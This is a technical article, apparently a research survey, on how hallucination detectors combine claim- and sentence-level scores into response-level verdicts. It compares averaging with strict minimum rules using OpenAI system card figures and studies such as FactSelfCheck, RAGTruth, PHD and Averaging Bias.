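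Small errors also compound under the product rule. Suppose every unit has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, but the detector gives each a score of 0.97. For 25 units the product is 0.47 when it should be 0.78, and for 100 units it is 0.05 when it should be 0.37. The geometric mean avoids this problem because it stays at 0.97 at any length. As long as a response has fewer than K supported claims, F1@K is proportional to the number of claims that pass, so an average that is 1.7% too low makes F1@K 1.7% too low as well.

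### Do the mistakes occur independently?

The strict rule's figures assume that a false alarm on one unit doesn't make a false alarm on the next more likely, but real detectors can easily violate this assumption. If a search for Ines Halvorsen turns up a different woman with the same name, the checker may reject all six true statements. In the extreme case, where the detector raises false alarms on either every unit of a flawless response or none, it flags 5% of flawless responses whatever their length. Dependence of this kind would therefore lower the 72% figure for 25 units.

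When the detector's mistakes are dependent, the averaging rule's bias stays the same, but the noise no longer averages out. If the mistakes on any two units have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation for 100 units is 8 points rather than 2.5, and adding more units never brings it below 7.

A similar question arises for the errors that the language model makes. Are they spread evenly over its responses or concentrated in a few bad ones? OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT traffic from August 2025 allow a rough test, since they include the average number of correct claims per response as well as the share of wrong claims. For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims and an error rate of 4.5% imply about 7.5 claims in total. If errors were independent, 1 − 0.955^7.5, or 29%, of its responses would contain at least one. The same calculation for all four models gives:

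| Model | Claims per response | Wrong claims | Responses with any error, if independent | Responses with a major error, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 4.5% | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 9.6% | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 12.9% | 66% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 12.7% | 70% | 22.0% |

The reported rates are three to six times lower than the prediction. Heavy clustering of errors could produce this gap, but so could a difference in counting between the last two columns. OpenAI includes minor errors in the share of wrong claims but not in the share of responses.

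Clustering is unlikely to explain all of it. If it did, every error would be major, and gpt-5-thinking's wrong claims, about 0.34 per response on average, would all fall in 4.8% of the responses. Those responses would have about 7 wrong claims each, while the average response has only 7.5 claims in total. For o3, it would be 5 wrong claims out of 8.8. A few responses may be that bad, but it is hard to believe that nearly all responses with an error are.

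If errors are independent and the gap comes only from leaving out minor ones, 14% of gpt-5-thinking's wrong claims would have to be major, and between 19% and 23% for the other three models. Those shares are plausible, so counting only major errors probably explains much of the gap, and the figures are compatible with anything from no clustering of errors to a fair amount of it. Differences in response length don't change this much. If half of gpt-5-thinking's responses had 1 claim and the other half had 14, the prediction would fall only from 29% to 26%.

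Zhao and colleagues measured one kind of clustering more directly. They marked each claim in a GPT-4o biography, in order, as 0 (supported) or 1 (unsupported), and measured how strongly each value correlated with later ones. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart, so errors in a biography rarely come in long runs. But the formula first subtracts each biography's average error rate, which removes any difference between good and bad biographies. A model that wrote flawless biographies of famous people and poor ones of obscure people could get the same result.

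### OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, uses the same pair of measures. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* gives these values:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

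OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports nearly the same response-level numbers. With search, 6.1% of GPT-5.2's answers and 8.8% of GPT-5.1's contained errors. Without search, the gap between the models shrinks to 0.7 percentage points (12.0% against 12.7%).

Between the August and December figures, GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model's accuracy would normally move both in the same direction.

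The share of responses with a major error can't be larger than the average number of wrong claims per response. GPT-5.2 had major errors in 5.8% of responses and got 0.8% of claims wrong, so its responses must average at least 7 claims. The average could be that low only if nearly every wrong claim were major and alone in its response. It is probably much higher, perhaps because the grader now splits text more finely. OpenAI notes that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. Without the exact number of claims per response, the December figures can't be used to test independence, and neither column can be compared safely with August.

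In 2026, OpenAI began publishing results for a harder set of prompts, taken from conversations in which users had reported factual errors. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that on these prompts, the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its whole responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. The gap was wider for the next model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

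The arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong and makes 10 claims per response. If errors are independent, 65% of its responses contain a mistake. A successor with an error rate a third lower but 15 claims per response would make a mistake in 64% of them, so a reader of whole responses would hardly notice the improvement. Even if both models made 10 claims per response, the share of responses with a mistake would fall by less than the error rate. It would drop from 65% to 50%, a 23% reduction rather than 33%, because removing some of the errors in a response often leaves at least one behind.

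OpenAI has since dropped the claim-level figure from its results on these prompts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both report how often a response contains any error and how often the model repeats the error the user had reported. Astra does clearly better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These measures are arguably closer to what users care about, but readers can no longer tell whether a model improved by getting more claims right or by making fewer claims.

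A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of responses or of claims. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the "hallucination rate" in Astra's launch post changed from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release, while Sol's changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. A rate of 2% would be excellent as a share of responses, but as a share of claims it would mean that about 40% of responses with 25 claims contain an error, if errors are independent. Small corrections also matter more when rates are this low. Both rates fell by 2 to 3 points, but Sol's went from about three times Astra's to almost five times.

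### Do longer answers get less accurate?

So far we have assumed that each claim has the same chance of being wrong however long the response is. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, varying only the requested length, from about 100 to 500 words in steps of 100. Their checker first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page, then searches the web if the page doesn't support it. It matched the majority human judgment on 89% of the 786 claims, compared with 84% for SAFE.

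Factual precision fell slightly as answers got longer. For biographies, it was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

Zhao and colleagues considered three possible causes and designed a test for each, using the biographies:

- **Early errors lead to later ones.** They changed facts in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of the first sentence dropped from 97% to 83%, as intended. The second sentence was only half a point less accurate than in the unaltered version, and everything after the first sentence was, if anything, slightly more accurate (91.2% against 90.8%).
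- **A long preceding text makes the model less accurate.** They asked for a 200-word section on the person's career after a section on early life, and varied the length of the early-life section. Precision in the career section was 92.5% after 100 words and 92.3% after about 400.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Total length was the same, but the single topic required more detail. Covering two topics was more accurate for every pair they tried, by 2.3 to 2.9 points. For early life and career, precision was 88.3% with two topics and 86.0% with one.

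The third explanation, "facts exhaustion", fits the results best, and it also fits the paper's examples. In 100 words on the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became acting chief justice. The 200-word version added a wrong year for his promotion to chief justice of another court.

The checker could cause part of the decline. Longer biographies may contain more obscure details, which are harder to confirm even when true, and this checker counts every unconfirmed claim as an error. A constant false-alarm rate couldn't produce a downward trend, because it would lower the scores of short and long responses about equally. But the 89% agreement is an overall figure, so it doesn't rule out a higher false-alarm rate for obscure claims. The experiments also used only one model, from 2024. Newer models may know more details and so run out of them later, and a model that searches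 the web can look up more.

Between 100 and 500 words, the score under the averaging rule falls by only four points. The score under the strict rule falls much more, mainly because a longer answer contains more claims. Suppose a 100-word biography has 12 claims, a 500-word one has 60, and errors are independent. At 94.5% precision, 51% of the short biographies would be free of errors. Only 3% of the long ones would be if precision stayed at 94.5%, and about 0.25% at the measured precision of 90.5%.

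## Which combined scores best predict whether a long answer is accurate?

The best combined score depends mostly on how an experiment defines accuracy. Averaging does best when accuracy means the share of true claims. Taking the worst score does better when a single error makes a text false, but the only direct comparison of this kind combines fact scores into sentence scores, not sentence scores into response scores. Two benchmarks do label whole responses strictly, but a checker that gave every response the same verdict would match or beat most of the methods researchers have tried on them.

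### Claims are easier to score than sentences

Bouchard and colleagues ran the fullest comparison. They asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick) for 500 short biographies and facts about 400 topics in science and geography. For each prompt, they kept one response to check and generated ten more from the same model. The responses were short, averaging 80 to 156 words and 22 to 32 claims.

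Like SelfCheckGPT, their detectors measure agreement among the samples. The simplest uses a small entailment model to estimate how strongly each of ten extra responses supports a claim, then averages the results. A more elaborate one builds a network that links each distinct claim from all the responses to the responses that support it, and gives high scores to central claims. A third turns the claim into a question, has the model answer it six times, and measures whether the answers agree. There are similar detectors for sentences.

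Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether units were true by comparing them with the Wikipedia article on the topic. When GPT-4o regraded samples of 400 units, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences.

Across ten settings (five models, each tested on two question sets), the best AUROC for claims ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, while no detector got above 0.716 for sentences. The simplest claim detector was the best or within 0.01 of the best in every setting. Using more than five extra responses usually raised its AUROC by less than 0.01.

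Sentences are harder partly because each one holds about five claims, and a single wrong claim can make the sentence false. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were correct, but only 46% of sentences were. If errors were independent, 20% of sentences would be correct. The higher figure of 46% suggests that errors cluster in the same sentences, although overlapping claims that fail together could explain part of the difference.

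### A better claim detector can give a worse response score

Bouchard and colleagues averaged the unit scores in each response and correlated that average with the share of the response's units that were correct. Each model's best correlation was between 0.60 and 0.74 on biographies and between 0.37 and 0.62 on science and geography. The average score accounts for about 55% of the variation in accuracy between responses when the correlation is 0.74, and about 14% when it is 0.37.

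Averaged sentence scores did worse than averaged claim scores. On biographies, the best averaged sentence scores reached 0.49 to 0.57, depending on the model. For all five models, this was lower than the result of a check that measures only how similar the whole response is to the extra responses (0.54 to 0.67). The 0.62 on science and geography also came from a whole-response check, though the best combined score for that model was nearly as high, at 0.61.

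It would be natural to expect the best claim detector to give the best response score. On biographies it roughly does. On science and geography, the order reverses:

| Model | Support from extra responses: AUROC for claims | Support from extra responses: correlation for responses | Question and answer: AUROC for claims | Question and answer: correlation for responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
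| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The question-and-answer detector is barely better than guessing on single claims. Bouchard and colleagues explain that many claims don't convert into good questions. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which the model can correctly answer with "comedian" one time and "writer" the next. Yet for every model in the table, the detector's average score better predicts the accuracy of the whole response.

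They suggest that noise in the claim scores may compound when the scores are combined, but noise alone doesn't explain why the noisier detector did better. A more likely reason is that the two metrics measure different things. AUROC is higher when a detector ranks true claims above false ones, including within the same response, while the correlation depends only on differences between responses.

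Suppose two answers about mountains contain ten claims each, nine of them true in the first answer and six in the second. There is a lot to say about the first mountain, so the extra responses mention other facts, and the answer's true claims score only 0.5 and its false claim 0.1. The extra responses about the second mountain repeat the same few facts, so that answer's true claims score 0.9 and its false ones 0.4. Every true claim scores higher than every false one, so the AUROC is 1. But the first answer averages 0.46 and the second 0.70, so the less accurate answer gets the better score. Using the share of claims that score above 0.45 instead would give the correct accuracies, 90% and 60%. Bouchard and colleagues didn't include this rule in their comparison.

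Something like this may have happened with the science and geography questions, because Bouchard and colleagues chose the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles. They also tried a version of the simplest detector that lowers a claim's score only when an extra response contradicts it, not when one merely omits it. On these topics, this version ranked claims less accurately for all five models, but its average score tracked the accuracy of responses better. On biographies it was worse at both, perhaps because an invented detail about an obscure person rarely comes up again and so is rarely contradicted.

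### Averaging against other rules

Bouchard and colleagues also replaced the average with three other rules. The geometric mean and the rank-weighted mean performed nearly as well as the average, and gave a higher correlation in roughly a fifth of the combinations of model and detector. The strict rule, which takes the minimum, lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. They conclude that a single low-confidence claim is a poor indicator of the whole response's accuracy, but add that the minimum may still be better in high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

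This is decent evidence that averaging is the best of these rules for estimating the share of true claims, but much weaker evidence about accuracy in general, because the true scores are averages too. Even a perfect detector would do badly on this test if its scores were combined by taking the minimum. A response with one false claim and a response with twenty would both get 0, so the minimum could separate only flawless responses from the rest.

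The data also contain too few flawless responses to test the strict rule properly. The five models got between 65% and 79% of their claims right, so if errors were independent, fewer than 1% of responses would be flawless. Clustering of errors would raise that figure, but probably not enough to make flawless responses about as common as flawed ones.

Another weakness of the labels is that they come from comparing each unit with one Wikipedia article, the same kind of check that wrongly rejected true claims in Zhao and colleagues' study. If the articles omit more true facts for some topics than for others, part of the variation in the "true" scores comes from differences in Wikipedia's coverage.

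### Dropping the doubtful claims

Unit scores are useful even when they aren't combined. Bouchard and colleagues found that dropping the less confident half of the claims raised accuracy in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 0.72 to about 0.90. It also helped with the other models and the other question set, by varying amounts. The simplest claim detector generally gave the largest gains and the question-and-answer detector the smallest. After this filtering, a language model can rewrite the remaining claims as a new response.

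The filter removes more true claims than false ones. Of 100 initial claims, 72 are correct. The filter keeps 50, of which 45 are correct, so it removes 27 true claims and 23 false ones.

Filtering helps even more under the strict rule, because it leaves fewer claims as well as better ones. An average biography by this model has 22 claims. If errors are independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 such biographies are flawless before filtering, compared with about 31% after filtering, when 11 claims remain at 90% accuracy. Most of the filtered biographies would still contain an error. Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtered text may also look more trustworthy than it is, because filtering removes doubtful claims instead of flagging them.

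Unit scores can also guide a model's corrections. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o biographies written by the older model GPT-3 and asked it to fix them without external sources. After correction, 23% of sentences were factual when GPT-4o had no hints, 25% when it had a list of suspect sentences, and 31% when it had a list of suspect facts. A combined score for the response wouldn't identify which sentences or facts were suspect.

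### Good calibration for responses can hide bad calibration for claims

Dropping the lowest-scoring half of the claims only requires scores that rank the claims well. A rule such as "keep every claim with at least 80% confidence" also requires the claim scores to be calibrated, and good calibration of the response score doesn't prove that they are.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared the two levels in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, using biographies and two broader question sets. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of items with similar confidence, weighted by group size. An error of zero means perfect calibration. For each response, they averaged confidence and accuracy over its claims.

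The error was almost always larger for claims than for responses. With biographies by Llama 3 8B, a detector based on repeated samples had an error of 10.0 points for claims and 5.6 for responses. With Mistral 7B, a detector that shows the model the context and asks it whether a claim is true had an error of 24.8 points for claims and 8.3 for responses.

Averaging confidence across claims can hide overconfidence in some and underconfidence in others. Suppose claims with a stated confidence of 90% are right 80% of the time, and claims with a stated confidence of 50% are right 60% of the time. A response with equal numbers of each has an average confidence of 70% and an expected accuracy of 70%, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though the confidence for every claim is off by 10 points.

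Averaging can't help if a detector is too confident about nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues tested a score that ignores samples that don't mention a claim. If two samples out of ten repeat an invented detail and the other eight never mention it, this score is 2/2, or 1.00, while the ordinary score is 2/10, or 0.20. On Llama's biographies, the error of the score that ignores those samples was 37.4 points for individual claims and 35.8 for whole responses.

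This score also tracked response accuracy less well than the ordinary score for all three smaller models on all three question sets. So ignoring unmentioned claims isn't a good general rule, even if something similar helped with Bouchard and colleagues' science and geography topics.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the calibration error for claims from 10.0 to 4.1 by combining the ordinary score with the model's own rating of each claim and adjusting the weights according to how far the two disagreed. They deliberately left out the standard techniques for recalibrating scores afterwards, which might reduce the error further.

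### When one error makes the text false

*FactSelfCheck* contains the clearest test of averaging against a strict rule because Sawczyn and colleagues changed only the rule, which the experiments with HallDetect never did. They split each sentence into facts such as "Robert Smith, member of, The Cure" and scored each fact by how many extra samples failed to support it. They then gave the sentence either the mean or the maximum of its facts' scores. A higher score means less support, so the maximum corresponds to the strict rule.

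The two test sets were the GPT-3 biographies that Manakul and colleagues used in 2023 and a new set called FavaMultiSamples, which has answers to questions from many fields. People labelled each sentence. The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve. The area is large if a detector finds most of the false sentences with few false alarms. Random guessing gives an area about equal to the share of sentences that are false.

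| How the facts get their scores | GPT-3 biographies: mean | GPT-3 biographies: maximum | FavaMultiSamples: mean | FavaMultiSamples: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model compares each fact with the sample texts | 91.0 | 92.5 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| A model compares each fact with facts from the samples | 90.2 | 91.8 | 35.8 | 40.6 |
| Exact matches between facts | 88.3 | 88.5 | 36.2 | 48.5 |
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 73.0 | 21.7 | 21.7 |

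The maximum won all six comparisons, by a small margin on the biographies and a large one on FavaMultiSamples. The share of false sentences may explain the difference. Nearly three quarters of the sentences in the biographies are false, so a false sentence probably often contains several wrong facts, and the mean detects it too. In the more accurate text of FavaMultiSamples, a wrong fact is more likely to be surrounded by correct ones, which lower the mean. The two sets also differ in other ways, including sentence length and the number of lists.

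The strict rule's advantage on sentences may not carry over to whole responses with strict labels, because a sentence has only a handful of facts and false alarms accumulate with length. Sawczyn and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

How much this matters depends on how many errors a flawed response contains. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark every unsupported or contradicted passage in 17,790 responses that six models wrote from source documents. In one case, the source gave weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the response gave weeks 20 to 32. They found at least one such error in 43% of the responses.

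GPT-4 made errors in 14% of its responses, and those responses contained 1.2 errors on average. Llama 2 13B made errors in 57% of its responses, with an average of 2.3 errors in each of those. These are old models, but if the pattern holds for newer ones, the errors in better models' responses are more isolated, and averaging sentence scores dilutes isolated errors the most.

RAGTruth also shows that a verdict on a response can be more reliable than the evidence behind it. Two annotators labelled every response independently and agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it was flawed, but only 78.8% of the time on the exact passages. Scores for whole responses also don't show whether a detector flagged the right statement, and some recent work reports only these scores. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for instance, calculates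 all its RAGTruth results per answer.

### Benchmarks that a constant verdict can beat

*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) introduced PHD, one of the first benchmarks for whole passages. PHD contains 300 short encyclopedia-style passages written by ChatGPT. A passage counts as false if it contains even a minor error or an unverifiable statement, and 78 of the 300 do.

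One method tested was a version of SelfCheckGPT that averages sentence scores, which is a lenient rule to use with strict labels. It flagged about 292 of the 300 passages. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 41.1%, slightly below the 41.3% that flagging every passage would have given.

The threshold is a more likely cause of this poor result than averaging. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold on GPT-3 biographies and attribute the result to the difference between the two models' texts. A simpler explanation may be that, by their description, all 200 passages in that set of biographies contain errors, so the best threshold for the set is one that flags every passage.

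The paper's own method, reverse validation, checks the passage as a whole instead of combining unit scores. It removes the subject's name from the passage and asks the model whom or what the text describes. If the model gives a different name, the passage fails. The better of two versions reached an F1 of 59.1%. It caught 77% of the false passages, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Some of these came from trivial mismatches, such as "Max Emanuel" for "Maximilian II Emanuel".

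F1 scores can make thresholds look more reliable than they are. Bouchard and colleagues found that claim thresholds carried over well between their two question sets. On biographies by Llama 4 Maverick, their simplest detector had an F1 of 0.840 with a threshold tuned on biographies and 0.812 with one tuned on science and geography. But F1 here appears to measure how well the detector picks out true claims, and since 69% of the claims were true, accepting every claim as true would give an F1 of about 0.81.

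The LHD benchmark has longer passages, averaging 644 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HaluEval 2.0, had people label the sentences of 300 passages. A passage counts as false if any of its sentences is false, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's overall impression. Their detector, which links facts in a graph, likewise fails a passage if it flags any sentence. They don't explain how they turned the other methods' sentence scores into passage verdicts.

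| Method | Accuracy on sentences | Accuracy on passages |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of linked facts (Li and colleagues' own) | 74.3% | 68.0% |
| Comparison of simpler fact graphs | 68.3% | 63.0% |
| Kernel language entropy | 61.0% | 56.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT with text similarity | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Decomposition and aggregation model | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Semantic entropy | 58.0% | 51.3% |
| Error-informed refinement | 57.3% | 53.0% |
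| Reverse validation | 52.3% | 36.7% |

All eight methods were less accurate on passages than on sentences, by 3 to 16 points. Length had little effect in a related test, although one would expect such a gap if small mistakes add up under a strict rule. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write passages on PHD's topics, five times as long as the originals. Their detector's accuracy on passages fell only from 71.3% to 70.0%, and the gap between sentences and passages hardly changed. They chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the test data, so all of these figures are probably too high.

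The bigger problem is that both datasets are unbalanced. Li and colleagues report that 91% of LHD's sentences are false, so flagging every sentence would be 91% accurate, far better than any method in the table. Only 26% of PHD's passages contain an error, so accepting every passage would be 74% accurate, which none of the eight methods reached in Li and colleagues' tests.

The LHD figures are also hard to reconcile with the strict rule. If 91% of sentences are false, a detector that classifies 74.3% of sentences correctly must flag at least 65% of them. Nearly every long passage would then contain a flagged sentence, and nearly every passage would also be false, so accuracy on passages should be above 90%, not 68%. Perhaps 91% is really the share of passages that are false, but then flagging every passage would still beat all eight methods.

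## Do human judgements of whole answers follow the strict rule?

People often break the strict rule by passing whole texts that contain an unsupported statement, even on benchmarks where a pass should mean that every statement is supported. They may be averaging across statements, but an annotator who tries to apply the strict rule and overlooks some errors would produce similar labels.

Researchers rank detectors by how well they agree with human labels, so labels that break the strict rule can distort the ranking. Suppose 60 of 100 summaries are flawless, 40 have one unsupported sentence each, and annotators wrongly pass 15 of those 40. A detector that applies the strict rule perfectly agrees with the labels on 85 summaries. A weaker detector that misses only those 15 errors agrees on all 100, so it ranks higher.

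### Sentence verdicts against a single label

The most direct test comes from Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias* (not the team behind *Atomic Calibration*). They had five open models judge every sentence against the source document, answering yes or no, because most summary benchmarks have only one label per summary. They then correlated the mean and the minimum of these verdicts with the summary's label. If the labels follow the strict rule and the models are accurate, the minimum should correlate better.

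They used four benchmarks. AggreFact-CNN has 1,017 news summaries of about three sentences. AggreFact-Other has 644 texts of about two sentences, more than half of them answers to experts' questions. DiverSumm has 563 summaries of about eight sentences, and the summary part of HaluEval has 20,000 of three or four. Each cell gives the correlation for the minimum, then for the mean:

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
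|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean won for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on both AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. Qwen3 8B's apparent tie on AggreFact-CNN is a win for the minimum by 0.002. On the three smaller benchmarks, each correlation has a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.10, larger than most of the gaps between the mean and the minimum. On DiverSumm, the minimum won for three of the five judges when Zhang and colleagues used the judges' probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

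### Could the judges' own mistakes explain it?

False alarms distort the minimum more than the mean, so noisy judges could make the mean match the labels better even if every label follows the strict rule.

Zhang and colleagues answer with a proof that this can't happen as long as the judge's error rate stays below a certain threshold. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Every sentence has the same chance p of being supported, independently of the others.
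- The judge errs equally often on supported and unsupported sentences, and its errors are independent.
- The label depends only on how many of the summary's sentences are supported.

With a perfect judge and strict labels, the minimum is identical to the label, so its correlation is 1. For summaries of M sentences, the square of the mean's correlation is

M × p^(M − 1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M − 1))

which is always below 1. Both correlations change smoothly as the judge gets worse, so the minimum must stay ahead up to some error rate.

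If each sentence in a three-sentence summary has an 80% chance of being supported, a perfect judge's minimum sentence score has a correlation of 1 with the strict labels, and its mean score has a correlation of 0.89. If the judge errs on 10% of sentences, the correlations fall to 0.68 and 0.65. At 15% both are 0.55, and just above that the mean correlates better, even though the labels follow the strict rule exactly.

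Zhang and colleagues calculated that, on the real benchmarks, the minimum should work best when the judge's error rate is below 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN, 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and 50% on DiverSumm and HaluEval. They then checked the judges by hand, labelling every sentence in 25 summaries from each benchmark. The judges erred on 12% to 16% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 14% to 29% on AggreFact-Other, and each range is below the threshold for that benchmark.

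The margins are thin, though. On AggreFact-CNN, the upper bounds of the 95% confidence intervals for the error rates range from 22% to 26%, above the threshold for all five judges. The paper's main text describes the intervals as staying below the threshold, but its appendix contradicts this.

The assumption of independent sentences is a bigger problem. Suppose every text has two sentences, either both supported or both unsupported, with equal numbers of each kind, and all the labels are correct. If a judge had a 20% error rate, the mean of its verdicts would have a correlation of 0.73 with the labels and the minimum only 0.63, because averaging two verdicts with the same correct answer cancels some of the noise. The mean would therefore do better even with unbiased labels and an error rate well below the 32.2% threshold.

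AggreFact-Other might contain many texts like this, but the manual check can't settle whether it does, because 54% of the sampled sentences were fragments or unclear, leaving 28 usable sentences in 25 texts. The judges also seem to flag too much on this benchmark. For two of them, the maximum sentence score worked better than the mean, and using the maximum is like passing a text if any one sentence is supported. Annotators are unlikely to follow that rule. A more likely explanation is that the prompt told the judges to call a sentence unfaithful when in doubt.

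The narrow gaps on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't show that those labels are strict, either. Zhang and colleagues simulated annotators who pass some summaries if at least half of the sentences are supported and apply the strict rule to the rest. With a perfect judge, the mean beat the strict rule by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN when 60% of the labels were lenient. On DiverSumm, the two rules tied when 40% were lenient. A small gap is therefore possible even when many labels are lenient, but the simulation doesn't measure how many of the real labels are.

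### Where the labels come from

HaluEval gives the statistically clearest result, with a margin of error of 0.01, but its labels come from how the summaries were made, not from people reading and judging them. The faithful half are existing summaries of news articles, and the other half are false summaries written by ChatGPT. Some of the existing summaries end with links or teasers for other stories, which a sentence judge will flag. The result shows that HaluEval's labels don't follow the strict rule, but it doesn't show how people judge whole texts.

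The other benchmarks mix several kinds of label. For 300 of the AggreFact-CNN summaries, annotators marked individual words or passages, and a summary counts as unfaithful if they marked any. The strict rule is built into those labels, so they can be too lenient only if annotators missed an error. Another 399 summaries come from SummEval, where annotators rated the whole summary from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as faithful only if every annotator gave it a 5. These annotators could have let accurate sentences offset an error, although requiring the top score should limit this.

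Missed errors alone can make the mean sentence score match human judgements better than the minimum does. Suppose annotators notice each unsupported sentence 60% of the time and reject a summary as soon as they notice one. They will pass 40% of the summaries with one unsupported sentence but only 6% of those with three. Their labels then track the share of supported sentences, even though no annotator is averaging. The correlations can't distinguish missed errors from the lenient impression that Zhang and colleagues propose. The difference matters because asking for a verdict on every sentence would fix averaging but would do less for errors that annotators overlook.

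### What the manual audit found

Rereading the texts gives stronger evidence that the labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues called a summary suspicious if its label was "faithful" but all five judges flagged at least one sentence. They reviewed up to 25 suspicious summaries per benchmark and checked the sentences that all five judges had flagged, without seeing the labels or verdicts.

| Benchmark | Suspicious share of summaries labelled faithful | Summaries reviewed | Flagged sentences truly unsupported |
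|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 25 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 6 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 25 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Some of these are plain factual errors. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, but according to the source the team's manager was six games away from the title. Others are leftovers from web pages, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. A reader who called that summary faithful may have quite reasonably ignored the leftover text rather than averaging it in with the rest.

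The samples are too small for precise rates, but they show that the labels contain real errors. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the confirmed cases suggest that only a few percent of the summaries labelled faithful contain an error. This is probably an underestimate, because a summary counted only if all five judges flagged it, and on AggreFact-CNN the judges seem to miss subtle errors. The manual check there found a mix of supported and unsupported sentences in 28% of summaries, while the judges found one in 14%.

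Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment on single sentences. They split each of about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labelled individually into about five claims, and had the same judges check the claims. The mean beat the minimum in all ten comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.16. In Sawczyn and colleagues' *FactSelfCheck*, by contrast, the strict rule predicted human labels of sentences better than the mean did. Judge errors may explain the difference. The reviewers examined 20 sentences in which all five judges had flagged a claim, and found a real error in only 9.

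### Ranking and training on lenient labels

If the labels are lenient, scoring detectors by their agreement with the labels favours lenient detectors. A detector that averages its sentence verdicts may then beat one that applies the strict rule, without being any better at finding errors. Bouchard and colleagues' comparison has a similar circularity, since its true scores were also averages, but the problem is harder to notice here because the labels look strict.

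Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained on such lenient labels may learn to accept or write long responses that are only mostly right, though they didn't train a model to test this. The effect would probably be worst for a detector meant to catch isolated errors, because the texts most useful for training it are the ones annotators wrongly passed.

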